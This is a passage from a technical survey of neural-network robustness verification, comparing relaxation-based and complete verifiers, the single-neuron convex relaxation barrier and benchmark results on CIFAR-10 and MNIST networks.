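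RGS made it possible to train a larger, five-layer network. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, DeepPoly with RGS reached 54.91%, ahead of 53.81% for MTL-IBP and 45.36% for IBP. But DeepPoly reached 53.16% with ordinary gradients, so most of its lead over IBP came from the tighter bound, and smoothing added less than two points. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that, at a jump, the averaged gradients RGS uses need not match the gradient of the averaged loss. In the one-neuron example, the averaged gradient still points the wrong way, with a slope of about +0.84. RGS may therefore help for some reason other than removing jumps.

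The practical obstacle to training with tighter relaxations is the computation they require. Balauca and colleagues could not train the seven-layer network used in most current comparisons because DeepPoly's bounds took too much computation. In the 2025 conference version of their benchmark, Mao and colleagues still describe IBP's intervals as the most effective approximation for training. In 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* also places IBP at the core of all recent leading methods, and Kaulen and colleagues report that IBP-based training gives the best results. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes training with IBP and using tighter bounds in complete verifiers. It also cites recent findings that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, which is a reason to keep trying to train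 with them.

### One network, several verdicts

Training adapts a network to one way of computing bounds, so the network may be hard to certify with another verifier. Jovanović and colleagues certified each of their networks with every relaxation. The table shows certified accuracy for the convolutional MNIST network at radius 0.3. The headings for CROWN and Fast-Lin appear to be swapped in the published matrix. The table here reverses them, since only that order agrees with the paper's main results.

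| Trained with | Certified by IBP | Fast-Lin | CROWN | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 86.8% | 12.4% | 46.7% | 64.9% |
| hBox | 83.7% | 26.3% | 50.3% | 73.4% |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.0% | 59.5% | 67.6% | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin | 0.4% | 69.8% | 74.0% | 60.9% |
| CROWN | 0.0% | 65.2% | 70.2% | 55.1% |

The IBP-trained network scores 86.8% when verified with IBP and 12.4% when verified with Fast-Lin. Every certificate behind the 86.8% is valid, so the lower score reflects Fast-Lin's loose bounds on this network and is not evidence that the network is fragile. A generally tighter relaxation can give looser bounds than IBP because, as in the earlier example of h₁ − h₂, a sloping lower line can allow negative values for a ReLU's output, while IBP's lower bound never goes below zero.

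The verifier need not be exactly the one used in training. CROWN certifies more images than Fast-Lin does on the network trained with Fast-Lin, and the two relaxations share the same upper line. The effect of matching the verifier to the training method also depends on the radius. At a radius of 0.1, all of these verifiers certified between 92% and 95% of images on the IBP-trained network, although IBP still certified almost nothing on the CROWN-trained one.

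A complete verifier with unlimited time would remove the dependence. Gowal and colleagues used a mixed-integer solver for this reason, citing several earlier papers which found that training with one verifier's bound makes a network easy to certify only with that verifier. The dependence returns under a time limit. For example, MN-BaB scored near zero on adversarially trained networks in the benchmark by Mao and colleagues.

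Certified accuracy therefore depends on both the training method and the verifier, so researchers comparing methods have to state which of the two they vary. Jovanović and colleagues vary both at once in their main results, whereas Balauca and colleagues and Mao and colleagues vary the training and keep MN-BaB as the verifier. Even when the verifier is fixed, the ranking can depend on which one is used. Of the five training methods in the table, IBP training ranks first when IBP is the verifier and last when CROWN is.

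## The taxonomy of methods and the ranking by tightness

Li and colleagues rank verifiers by tightness, from T1 for the loosest incomplete methods to T7 for the tightest. The ranking is part of a taxonomy that sorts methods by the guarantee they give, the networks they cover and the technique they use. It is doubtful, however, that verifiers have any general order, because a verifier's score depends so much on how the network was trained.

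### A tree with four levels

The top level of the taxonomy separates complete from incomplete verifiers, and the next separates deterministic from probabilistic ones. Below that, Li and colleagues sort methods by the kind of network and then by core technique. In the table, L is the number of layers, w the number of neurons per layer and S the number of noisy copies. Brackets mark norms for which a method works but gives looser bounds. The dataset column shows the largest images on which researchers had demonstrated certification at a radius of at least 1/255 by 2022.

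| Core technique | Guarantee and network | Norms | Largest dataset | Cost per input | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic solvers, extended simplex | complete, ReLU | mainly ℓ∞ | MNIST | 2^(Lw) | exact |
| Mixed-integer programming | complete, ReLU | mainly ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | 2^(Lw) | exact |
| Branch and bound | complete, ReLU | ℓ∞, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | 2^(Lw) | exact |
| Multi-neuron relaxation | incomplete, general | ℓ∞ (ℓ1, ℓ2) | CIFAR-10 | Lw³ to 2^(Lw) | T7 |
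| Semidefinite relaxation | incomplete, general | ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | polynomial | T6 |
| Full linear programme | incomplete, general | ℓ∞ (ℓ1, ℓ2) | CIFAR-10 | polynomial | T5 |
| Polyhedra (CROWN, DeepPoly), duality | incomplete, general | ℓ∞ (ℓ1, ℓ2) | Tiny ImageNet | Lw³ | T4 |
| Zonotopes | incomplete, general | ℓ∞ (ℓ1, ℓ2) | Tiny ImageNet | Lw³ | T3 |
| IBP | incomplete, general | ℓ∞ (ℓ1, ℓ2) | Tiny ImageNet | Lw² | T2 |
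| Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network | incomplete, general | ℓ2 | Tiny ImageNet | Lw² | T1 |
| Lipschitz-bounded layers | incomplete, special layers | ℓ∞, ℓ2 | Tiny ImageNet | Lw² | none |
| Curvature | incomplete, non-ReLU | ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | Lw³ | none |
| Smoothing with discrete noise | incomplete, smoothed | ℓ1 | ImageNet | SLw² | none |
| Smoothing, votes only | probabilistic, smoothed | ℓ1, ℓ2 (ℓ∞) | ImageNet | SLw² | ST1 to ST3 |
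| Smoothing, votes and their gradient | probabilistic, smoothed | ℓ1, ℓ2 (ℓ∞) | ImageNet | SLw² | ST4 |

Zonotope methods enclose each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. Duality-based methods bound the margin using the multipliers of a dual problem. Curvature methods bound a network's second derivatives, so they do not apply to ReLU networks. One entry in the table is out of date, because LiResNet and LipNeXt have since produced Lipschitz certificates on ImageNet.

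Smoothing methods are ranked separately because a smoothed classifier is a different classifier from the network it is built from. Every step in that ranking is based on theory. Using the gradient of the vote clearly helps against ℓ1 perturbations but helps only a little against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations.

Li and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of training. Regularisation penalises properties that hinder the intended verifier, such as unstable neurons for branch and bound or a large Lipschitz constant for Lipschitz certificates. Relaxation-based training, such as IBP training, minimises a loss computed from a verifier's bounds. Augmentation trains a network on noisy images to prepare it for smoothing, often with a penalty for predictions that change with the noise. 1-Lipschitz networks fit this scheme poorly because their layers enforce the Lipschitz constraint without a penalty.

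Papers still use the upper levels of the tree, sometimes in reduced form. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) names only two categories of verification, complete deterministic and incomplete deterministic, neither of which includes randomised smoothing.

### Where the ranks come from

The evidence for the ranking from T1 to T7 differs from step to step. Li and colleagues ordered T1, T2 and T3 using their own benchmark. They ordered T3, T4 and T5 using theory from *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019). The steps up to T6 and T7 are based on observations in two other papers.

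The benchmark only partly supports the lowest ranks. Multiplying spectral norms certified no image on any of its CIFAR-10 networks, which is consistent with the bottom rank. But the T1 row also includes methods that bound the Lipschitz constant only near the input. Two of these, FastLip and RecurJac, certified 12% and 14% of images on the smallest adversarially trained network, while IBP certified none.

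The published CIFAR-10 figures show little sign that zonotopes are tighter than IBP. RefineZono, the zonotope verifier in the benchmark, certified images on only one of 14 networks, where it tied with IBP at 27%. IBP certified at least a quarter of the images on seven networks. RefineZono combines relaxation with exact solving, so the limit of 60 seconds per image may explain why it certified none on the other 13. The benchmark's website also has MNIST results and average certified radii, which may better support ranking zonotopes above IBP.

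The theory behind T3, T4 and T5 concerns the best that each family can achieve. A zonotope method must use parallel lines, whereas a polyhedral method may choose any lower slope between 0 and 1, so with the best slope it does at least as well. CROWN's rule does not always find that slope. For h₁ − h₂ in the two-input network at ε = 1, CROWN gave a lower bound of −3. Parallel lines give the lower bound z₁/2 − z₂/2 − 1 = x₂ − 1, which is at least −2, and −2 is the true minimum of h₁ − h₂.

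The boundaries between these ranks are also blurred. Salman and colleagues group Fast-Lin, which uses parallel lines, with the zonotope method DeepZ, but Li and colleagues count it as polyhedral and therefore T4. Several duality-based methods listed at T4 are as tight as the full linear programme at T5.

Semidefinite relaxation is usually tighter than the linear programme, but Salman and colleagues point out that neither is always tighter. The linear programme can be tighter when a layer has a single neuron. For h = ReLU(x) with x between −0.5 and 2, the true value of h at x = 0 is 0. The linear programme's triangle relaxation allows values up to 0.4 there, while the semidefinite relaxation allows values up to 0.5 if it encodes the input limits as (x + 0.5)(x − 2) ≤ 0.

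The ranking places multi-neuron methods first for tightness because of Müller and colleagues' experiments with PRIMA, but these methods need enough running time to achieve that tightness. Within the benchmark's 60-second limit, k-ReLU certified 2% of images on one adversarially trained network, while CROWN certified 6%.

### Why the limits on hidden neurons matter

Li and colleagues state that the order of zonotopes, polyhedra and linear programmes holds only if the methods use the same limits l and u on the hidden neurons. Those limits determine the triangles, and a careful calculation at the output cannot make up for triangles that are too large.

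In the two-input network, the exact limits are −2ε and 2ε. If a linear programme uses −4ε and 4ε instead, the upper side of each triangle becomes h ≤ z/2 + 2ε, and the bound on h₁ + h₂ rises from 3ε to 5ε. CROWN with the exact limits still gives 3ε, and even IBP gives 4ε.

The verifiers in the benchmark obtain these limits in different ways, and CROWN-IBP uses the looser IBP. On the smallest adversarially trained network, CROWN certified 15% of images and CROWN-IBP 9%. On a larger network trained with CROWN-IBP, CROWN certified 22% and CROWN-IBP 28%. The time limit may explain part of this reversal, since CROWN is slower.

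α-CROWN can beat a linear programme with fixed limits, but not one whose hidden limits are themselves the optima of linear programmes. Narrower limits always give smaller triangles, so solving for every limit in turn produces the smallest triangles that this approach can reach.

### The single-neuron barrier

Salman and colleagues derived a general limit from that observation. Their framework covers verifiers that keep the equations of the linear layers and replace each activation function, one neuron at a time, with a convex region that contains its graph. For a ReLU, the triangle is the smallest such region. Any other region enlarges the set of values over which the verifier minimises the margin, so the minimum stays the same or falls. No verifier in the framework can therefore give a tighter bound than the linear programme with the tightest triangles.

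Dual methods seem to avoid the limits of ReLU relaxations, because they can start from the original network with its exact ReLUs. They weight the violation of each of the network's equations by a multiplier, add the weighted violations to the margin, and minimise the total. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound on the margin.

Using the exact ReLU in the dual problem does not tighten the bound. Once the multipliers are fixed, the Lagrangian is linear in each neuron's input z and output h, and a linear function has the same minimum over the graph of a ReLU as over the triangle around it. Salman and colleagues prove that the best dual bound of this kind equals the optimum of the relaxed problem. Their result also covers sigmoid, tanh and step activations, as well as max pooling with non-overlapping windows.

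Interval bounds, zonotopes, CROWN and the duality-based methods are all subject to this limit. The gap between the limit and the true margin depends on the network, and the theorem does not quantify it.

### Three ways to measure tightness

Researchers measure the distance between a verifier's bound and the truth in at least three ways:

- The gap to the exact optimum is the true minimum margin minus the verifier's lower bound, at a fixed radius.
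- The ratio of certified radii is the largest radius that the verifier can certify divided by the true robust radius.
- The accuracy gap is accuracy under attack minus certified accuracy, over a whole test set.

A variant of the two-input network shows how they can disagree. Let the margin be c − h₁ − h₂, where c is a constant equal to 2.2 for 50 of 100 correctly classified images and 4.5 for the other 50. At ε = 1 the true minimum margin is c − 2, so all 100 images are robust and accuracy under attack is 100%.

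| Verifier | Gap to the exact optimum at ε = 1 | Ratio of certified radii | Accuracy gap at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2 | 0.5 | 50 points |
| CROWN, full linear programme | 1 | 0.67 | 50 points |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 0.41 | 0.83 | 50 points |
| Multi-neuron relaxation | 0 | 1 | 0 points |

Although their bounds differ greatly, IBP and semidefinite relaxation have the same accuracy gap on these images because no image has a c between 2.41 and 4, where the difference in bounds would affect that gap. Multiplying all class scores by ten would multiply the gap to the optimum by ten and leave the other two measures unchanged.

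The gap to the optimum is suited to comparing bounding methods on one network. The ratio of radii allows comparisons between networks, but finding the true radius takes a lot of computation. The accuracy gap is the easiest to obtain from published results, but a weak attack makes the verifier look looser than it is.

### What 22 CPU-years of linear programming bought

Salman and colleagues measured how far the barrier lies from the true robustness by solving the linear programme for every hidden neuron and then for the output. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. They compared the results with those of a fast method by Wong and Kolter, which sets the dual variables by a simple rule, as Fast-Lin does. For reference values, they used a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack and a mixed-integer solver with an hour per problem.

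The next table covers MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. It shows 100% minus the published error rates. "Certified" training means training on the bound from Wong and Kolter's method.

| Training | Radius (ℓ∞) | Under attack (%) | Certified, mixed-integer (%) | Certified, linear programmes (%) | Certified, fast method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 89.94 | 86.52 | 73.59 | 64.89 |
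| Normal | 0.03 | 79.63 | 51.33 | 34.30 | 24.15 |
| Normal | 0.05 | 46.63 | 5.96 | 2.05 | 0.61 |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 95.83 | 94.22 | 89.96 | 86.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 84.14 | 65.63 | 38.41 | 28.66 |
| Certified | 0.1 | 86.61 | 85.55 | 82.76 | 81.68 |
| Certified | 0.3 | 42.71 | 40.15 | 39.83 | 33.15 |

Salman and colleagues conclude that the exact solution does not significantly narrow the gap between the fast method and the attack. This describes most of the normally and adversarially trained cases fairly, but some less well than others. On the adversarial network at radius 0.1, the linear programmes raised certified accuracy by almost 10 points but closed only 18% of the gap. At radius 0.03, they closed 36% of a much smaller gap.

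On the certified network at radius 0.3, by contrast, the linear programmes closed 70% of the gap, and most of the remaining gap came from the attack. The mixed-integer solver settled every image, so the true robust accuracy is known to be 40.15%. The linear programmes underestimated it by 0.32 points, and the attack overestimated it by 2.56. Salman and colleagues attach little weight to this case because the network misclassifies 39% of images even without a perturbation.

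A second experiment compared radii instead of accuracies, using ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. It searched for the largest radius that each method could certify and the smallest at which the PGD attack succeeded. On normally and adversarially trained MNIST networks, the attack's radii were 1.5 to 5 times the certified radii. The factor was below 1.5 on MNIST networks with certified training, and between 1.5 and 2 on all CIFAR-10 networks. As before, solving the linear programmes exactly made too little difference to close the gap.

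The factor of 1.5 to 5 is the gap between linear programming and the attack, though Li and colleagues cite it as the gap between linear programming and complete verification. The attack can only overestimate the true robust radius, so the gap to the exact radius may be smaller. The range is also only a rough estimate, because it comes from ten images per dataset.

### Ways past the barrier

Salman and colleagues list three sources of looseness within their framework. The relaxation treats the inputs to a layer's ReLUs as independent, errors in the bounds for early layers loosen the bounds for later ones, and every unstable neuron adds some error. Multi-neuron and semidefinite relaxations address the dependencies ignored by the first, and branch and bound removes the error of each neuron it splits.

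The mixed-integer results give a rough idea of how much splitting can gain. On the adversarial network at radius 0.1, the mixed-integer solver certified 65.63% of images, against 38.41% for the linear programmes. The solver ran out of time before deciding another 18%.

A verifier can also get past the barrier by relaxing each neuron separately as a function of all its inputs, which is exact on the two-input network. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) derives the tightest relaxation of this kind when each input lies in a known interval.

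The gain over the triangle can be large. Suppose a neuron computes h = ReLU(z), where z = x₁ + … + x₁₀ and every x lies between −1 and 1. At an input with five values of 1 and five of −1, z is 0 and so is h. The triangle spans z = −10 to z = 10 and allows h to be as large as 5 at z = 0. The relaxation in terms of all ten inputs allows only h = 0, because this input is a corner of the permitted box and so is not a weighted average of other points in it. With n inputs, the triangle's error in this example is n/2, consistent with a proposition in the paper that the gap can grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

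The drawback is the number of inequalities. A neuron with ten inputs may need 1,260 of them, and one with a hundred inputs about 5 × 10³⁰. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues avoid listing them all. Their method finds the inequality that any candidate solution violates most, in time proportional to the number of inputs, so a verifier can add inequalities only as needed.

Two verifiers use this idea. OptC2V solves a linear programme with the new inequalities, and the faster FastC2V propagates bounds backwards through the layers much as DeepPoly does. In experiments, FastC2V surpassed the linear programme with a triangle at every neuron, which is the best possible verifier under the barrier. In several cases the new methods also certified more images than k-ReLU.

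This result shows that the "single-neuron barrier" applies only to relaxations that treat a neuron as a function of z alone. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call their relaxation single-neuron, but Li and colleagues classify it as multi-neuron because it considers several input variables at once.

### Methods with more than one place in the tree

A time limit can turn a complete verifier into an incomplete one. By Li and colleagues' definition, a complete verifier returns "not verified" only if an adversarial example exists. Their benchmark also counts every timeout as "not verified", so the verifiers it lists as complete did not meet that definition under its 60-second limit.

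Branch and bound has no fixed tightness rank. Before its first split, β-CROWN has the bound of a T4 method, and with unlimited time it is exact. If it stops before then, the tightness of its bound depends on how many branches it has processed, and therefore on the hardware and time limit as well as the algorithm.

Verifiers that borrow techniques from several families are just as hard to classify. Li and colleagues discuss both GCP-CROWN and Active-Set under branch and bound and again under multi-neuron relaxation. Active-Set improves on Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' method of selecting inequalities. Li and colleagues' benchmark lists AI², an early verifier, as a complete branch-and-bound method, but an appendix cites it among the zonotope methods, and Salman and colleagues describe it as a relaxation.

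Li and colleagues also offer a view of the field that fits these hybrids better than the tree does. In this view, every verifier replaces the network with a simpler description that still contains all its possible outputs. Splitting a neuron or adding an inequality makes that description more precise but requires more computation. A hybrid therefore doesn't have to be assigned to a single branch of the tree. Comparing it with another verifier requires knowing how it bounds each case, where its limits on hidden neurons come from, which inequalities it adds, how it chooses neurons to split and how long it may run.

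## What happens as the network grows

A ranking by tightness leaves out a verifier's running time, which rises steeply with network size. Li and colleagues measured this effect most fully, running 17 deterministic verifiers in one toolbox on networks of 50 to about 230,000 neurons. Their study first circulated in 2020, and the final version appeared in 2023.

### Seven architectures, 17 verifiers

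The study uses three fully connected networks (FCNN) and four convolutional ones (CNN), all of them ReLU networks for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Layers | Neurons | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCNN A | 3 fully connected | 50 | 62,090 |
| FCNN B | 4 fully connected | 310 | 328,510 |
| FCNN C | 8 fully connected | 7,178 | 9,454,602 |
| CNN A | 2 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 6,254 | 214,918 |
| CNN B | 4 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 31,242 | 1,079,834 |
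| CNN C | 4 convolutional, 3 fully connected | 62,474 | 2,466,858 |
| CNN D | 5 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 229,898 | 17,247,946 |

The neuron counts include the ten outputs, so FCNN A has only 40 ReLUs.

Li and colleagues trained each architecture twice at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, once on attacked images (PGD adversarial training) and once with CROWN-IBP, which produced 14 networks. They gave every verifier 60 seconds per image on the same 100 test images, using a machine with a 24-core processor and one NVIDIA T4 graphics card, and counted timeouts as "not verified". They also ran a 100-step PGD attack from random starting points to get an upper bound on robust accuracy.

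With a limit of 60 seconds per image, each verifier takes up to 23 hours to process 100 images on each of 14 networks, and the whole benchmark took about two and a half months of computing. Li and colleagues give this running time as their reason for not trying longer limits.

### The gap between attack and certificate

The next table gives the best certified accuracy that any of the 17 verifiers reached on each network. All figures are percentages of the 100 images.

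| Network | Natural, attack-trained | Under attack | Best certified | Natural, CROWN-IBP-trained | Under attack | Best certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNN A | 33 | 22 | 19 | 31 | 28 | 27 |
| FCNN B | 37 | 23 | 7 | 30 | 26 | 25 |
| FCNN C | 26 | 19 | 0 | 39 | 34 | 30 |
| CNN A | 44 | 34 | 8 | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| CNN B | 53 | 33 | 1 | 48 | 39 | 36 |
| CNN C | 52 | 36 | 0 | 46 | 40 | 38 |
| CNN D | 66 | 41 | 0 | 46 | 31 | 28 |

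On the attack-trained networks, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy widens from 3 percentage points on FCNN A to 41 on CNN D. The largest network is the most accurate of the seven and withstands the attack most often, yet no verifier certified any image on it. On the CROWN-IBP-trained networks, the gap never exceeds 4 points, although the number of neurons rises more than 4,000-fold. Size therefore prevents verification only when networks are trained without regard to the verifier.

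On the CROWN-IBP-trained CNN A, the attack and the verifier both give 34%, so that is the true robust accuracy for these images. On the attack-trained FCNN A, both complete verifiers certify 19%. If they finished on every image, the true robust accuracy is 19% and the attack missed three adversarial examples.

Neither set of networks shows the best its training method can do. The CROWN-IBP-trained networks withstand the attack at least as often as their adversarially trained counterparts on six of the seven architectures, which is odd because adversarial training is meant to help networks withstand attacks. On FCNN C they are also 13 points more accurate on unperturbed images. The adversarially trained networks had 40 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.1, which probably did not suit an eight-layer fully connected network. The adversarially trained seven-layer network in Mao and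 colleagues' benchmark had a natural accuracy of 78.7% at the same radius. The CROWN-IBP networks were trained using the official code with default settings, and Mao and colleagues complain that researchers systematically under-tune such settings in work on certified training.

### Loose bounds or too little time

A verifier can score 0% because its bounds were too loose or because it ran out of time. The individual scores in the next table help to distinguish the two causes. They show certified accuracy, in percent, on four of the attack-trained networks. Every verifier scored 0% on the other three (FCNN C, CNN C and CNN D).

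| Verifier | FCNN A | FCNN B | CNN A | CNN B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer programme | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AI² | 19 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| k-ReLU | 15 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Full linear programme | 15 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CROWN | 15 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepPoly | 15 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| CNN-Cert | 15 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Fast-Lin | 15 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Wong and Kolter | 15 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IBP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
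| RecurJac | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| FastLip | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same verifiers scored as follows on the CROWN-IBP-trained networks.

| Verifier | FCNN A | FCNN B | FCNN C | CNN A | CNN B | CNN C | CNN D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer programme | 27 | 25 | 0 | 34 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| AI² | 27 | 23 | 22 | 34 | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| k-ReLU | 27 | 23 | 0 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full linear programme | 27 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
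| CROWN | 27 | 20 | 22 | 33 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepPoly | 27 | 20 | 22 | 33 | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| CNN-Cert | 27 | 20 | 0 | 33 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast-Lin | 25 | 18 | 19 | 26 | 15 | 7 | 0 |
| Wong and Kolter | 25 | 18 | 19 | 26 | 15 | 7 | 5 |
| CROWN-IBP | 27 | 22 | 28 | 34 | 31 | 32 | 25 |
| IBP | 27 | 25 | 30 | 34 | 35 | 38 | 28 |
| RecurJac | 27 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FastLip | 27 | 17 | 17 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

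CNN-Cert is a bound-propagation method adapted to convolutions. The tables omit four verifiers. RefineZono certified images only on the CROWN-IBP-trained FCNN A, and the two semidefinite verifiers and the product of spectral norms certified no images.

A verifier whose bounds are provably at least as tight as another's can score lower only if it fails to finish. The full linear programme, which also uses linear programming to compute the limits on hidden neurons, is at least as tight as IBP. But it scores 0% on the CROWN-IBP-trained CNN A, where IBP scores 34%, so it must have run out of time. This is unsurprising because the method needs two linear programmes for every neuron beyond the first hidden layer, whose limits have a simple formula. FCNN B needs about 400 linear programmes, so the time limit allows 0.15 seconds for each if they run one after another. FCNN C needs about 12,000, which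 reduces the time for each to 5 milliseconds.

The same reasoning applies to k-ReLU, which tightens DeepPoly's bounds. On the CROWN-IBP-trained FCNN B, it had time to do so and certified 23%, compared with DeepPoly's 20%. On the attack-trained FCNN B, which has the same architecture but different weights, the time limit reversed this order, and k-ReLU certified 2% while the looser DeepPoly and CROWN certified 6%. Attack-trained weights presumably leave more neurons unstable, which gives k-ReLU more groups to process.

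Comparing differently trained networks of the same architecture can also reveal loose bounds. IBP and the CROWN family do roughly the same amount of work on an architecture whatever its weights are. CROWN certified 22% on the CROWN-IBP-trained FCNN C, so it can finish on that architecture within a minute, and its 0% on the attack-trained version must come from loose bounds. This argument is a little weaker for implementations that skip stable neurons, because those run more slowly on networks with many unstable ones. IBP certified between 25% and 38% on every CROWN-IBP-trained network and nothing on any attack-trained one. It is fast enough to finish on all 14 networks, so its failures certainly come from loose bounds.

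The semidefinite methods need a lot of computation on CIFAR-10 whatever the size of the network, because their matrix has a row for every input as well as every neuron. An image has 3,072 values, so even FCNN A, with its 40 ReLUs, leads to a matrix with 3,113 rows and almost 5 million distinct entries. A score of 0% after one minute therefore gives no information about how tight these bounds are. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the scores of four methods (k-ReLU, RefineZono and both semidefinite verifiers) differ a lot from previously published ones, and attribute this to the time limit, the tuning and the choice of networks.

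AI², a complete verifier, gains 4 points over DeepPoly on the attack-trained FCNN A and 1 point on FCNN B. Its scores equal DeepPoly's on the attack-trained CNN A and on the CROWN-IBP-trained FCNN C and CNN B, as one would expect if its branching search reached the time limit before resolving any additional images.

### Nearly the same mathematics, different scores

CROWN and DeepPoly use almost the same calculation, and their scores agree on 13 of the 14 networks. The exception is the CROWN-IBP-trained CNN C, where DeepPoly certifies 7% and CROWN 0%. Fast-Lin and Wong and Kolter's method also use almost the same calculation, and they agree on every network except the CROWN-IBP-trained CNN D, where their scores are 5% and 0%.

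Both disagreements occur on the two largest architectures, which suggests that they come from the programs rather than the mathematics. The toolbox mostly wraps the original researchers' code, so a "common implementation" here means common networks, images, hardware and time limits, but each method runs its own program. On the CROWN-IBP-trained CNN C, DeepPoly, Fast-Lin and Wong and Kolter's method all reach 7%. CROWN's bounds should have been good enough to do about as well, so its code probably ran out of time or memory. Memory is a constraint at this scale. The first two layers of CNN D have 65,536 neurons each, and a full table of coefficients between them would fill the T4's entire 16 gigabytes of memory. Most of those coefficients are zero in a convolutional network, so a program that exploits this needs far less memory.

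These zeros qualify one of Li and colleagues' main findings, that IBP and CROWN achieve high certified accuracy on CROWN-IBP-trained networks while other verifiers fail. IBP does so at every size, but CROWN scores between 20% and 33% on the first five architectures, usually well below IBP, and 0% on the last two. CROWN-IBP, which takes less computation than CROWN, does keep up with IBP on large networks. The other verifiers don't all fail, either. DeepPoly does as well as CROWN or better on every architecture, and the mixed-integer solver has the highest score on CNN B, 36%.

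### What a longer limit would buy

More time would help some of these verifiers much more than others. In the worst case for a complete verifier, each additional unstable neuron doubles the number of branches. Raising the time limit from a minute to an hour then lets it handle about six more unstable neurons, and raising it from a minute to a day about ten more. Actual searches are rarely that bad, but a somewhat longer limit will not be enough for a network with thousands of unstable neurons.

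The full linear programme, by contrast, would finish if given hours or days per image. It would then certify at least every image that IBP or CROWN certifies, so its score on the CROWN-IBP-trained CNN C would rise from 0% to between 38% (IBP's score) and 40% (the accuracy under attack). It has much less to gain on the attack-trained networks. On FCNN A and FCNN B, where it did finish on at least some images, it certified exactly as many as CROWN (15% and 6%). Salman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on other networks after 22 CPU-years of linear programming.

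Most of the zeros for the slower methods, such as k-ReLU and the full linear programme, are therefore not a good guide to how tight those methods are, but they do show what to expect from them with one minute per image.

### What 100 images can resolve

With 100 images, a certified accuracy of 34% has a standard error of almost 5 points, and one of 8% has a standard error of almost 3. A score of 0% is also uncertain, because a verifier that can certify 3% of all test images would certify none of a random 100 about once in 21 draws.

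Comparisons between verifiers are more precise than this, because all of them were run on the same images. Only the images that one verifier certifies and the other doesn't help show which is better. On the attack-trained FCNN B, k-ReLU certifies two images and CROWN certifies six. If k-ReLU's two are among CROWN's six, the verifiers disagree on four images, all in CROWN's favour. If neither verifier had a general advantage, each of those images would be equally likely to favour either one, and all four would favour the same verifier one time in eight. This pair of scores is therefore weak evidence by itself. The evidence that k-ReLU falls behind because of the time limit comes from the wider pattern, such as its 0% against CROWN's 22% on the CROWN-IBP-trained FCNN C.

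| Images on which two verifiers disagree, all favouring the same one | Probability by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 6.3% |
| 6 | 3.1% |
| 7 | 1.6% |

A lead must be at least six images to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and larger if each verifier certifies some images that the other doesn't. DeepPoly's seven-image lead over CROWN on the CROWN-IBP-trained CNN C meets this standard. The mixed-integer solver's lead over IBP on CNN B (36% to 35%) and AI²'s lead over CROWN on the attack-trained FCNN B (7% to 6%) do not. Several of the verifiers that the study ranks as best lead by only one or two images.

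Comparisons between networks use the same images but are harder, because each network comes from a single training run. Repeated runs can differ by several points, as Jovanović and colleagues found with IBP training on MNIST. The best certified accuracy fell from 38% on CNN C to 28% on CNN D, with IBP achieving both scores. If IBP certified 20 images only on CNN C and 10 only on CNN D, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, even before allowing for differences between training runs. The largest network may have been harder to train well with default settings, but one run cannot establish this. On attack-trained networks, the fall from certifying 19 of 22 attack-surviving images to 0 of 41 is far too large to be explained by chance or differences between training runs.

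### Depth, width and connections

Several aspects of a network's size affect verifiers differently. Depth matters because each layer's bounds are computed from the previous layer's, including their errors. In the two-input network, CROWN's upper bound on h₁ + h₂ was 1.5 times the true maximum. If every layer loosened the bound by that factor, the final bound would be about 58 times the true maximum after ten layers. With an error of 10% per layer, it would be 2.6 times the true maximum. CROWN's errors don't compound quite this simply because it carries each formula back to the input. Still, Li and colleagues report that linear relaxations cannot certify meaningful robustness on networks with more than ten layers, which they attribute to the amplification of errors.

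Width affects both time and tightness. A neuron with more inputs adds up more separately bounded terms, and a wider network usually has more unstable neurons. Shi and colleagues estimate that in an untrained network, a layer whose neurons have n inputs each widens IBP's intervals by a factor of about √n/4. The next table multiplies this factor over the hidden layers of each architecture to combine the effects of width and depth. It also gives the number of connections, which is the number of multiplications needed to classify one image. A convolution has many more connections than weights because it uses the same weights at every position.

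| Network | Layers | Connections | IBP widening before training | Attack-trained: certified of those surviving attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNN A | 3 | 62,000 | 15 | 19 of 22 |
| CNN A | 4 | 930,000 | 78 | 8 of 34 |
| FCNN B | 4 | 330,000 | 87 | 7 of 23 |
| CNN B | 6 | 4.8 million | 1,000 | 1 of 33 |
| CNN C | 7 | 16 million | 23,000 | 0 of 36 |
| CNN D | 7 | 165 million | 200,000 | 0 of 41 |
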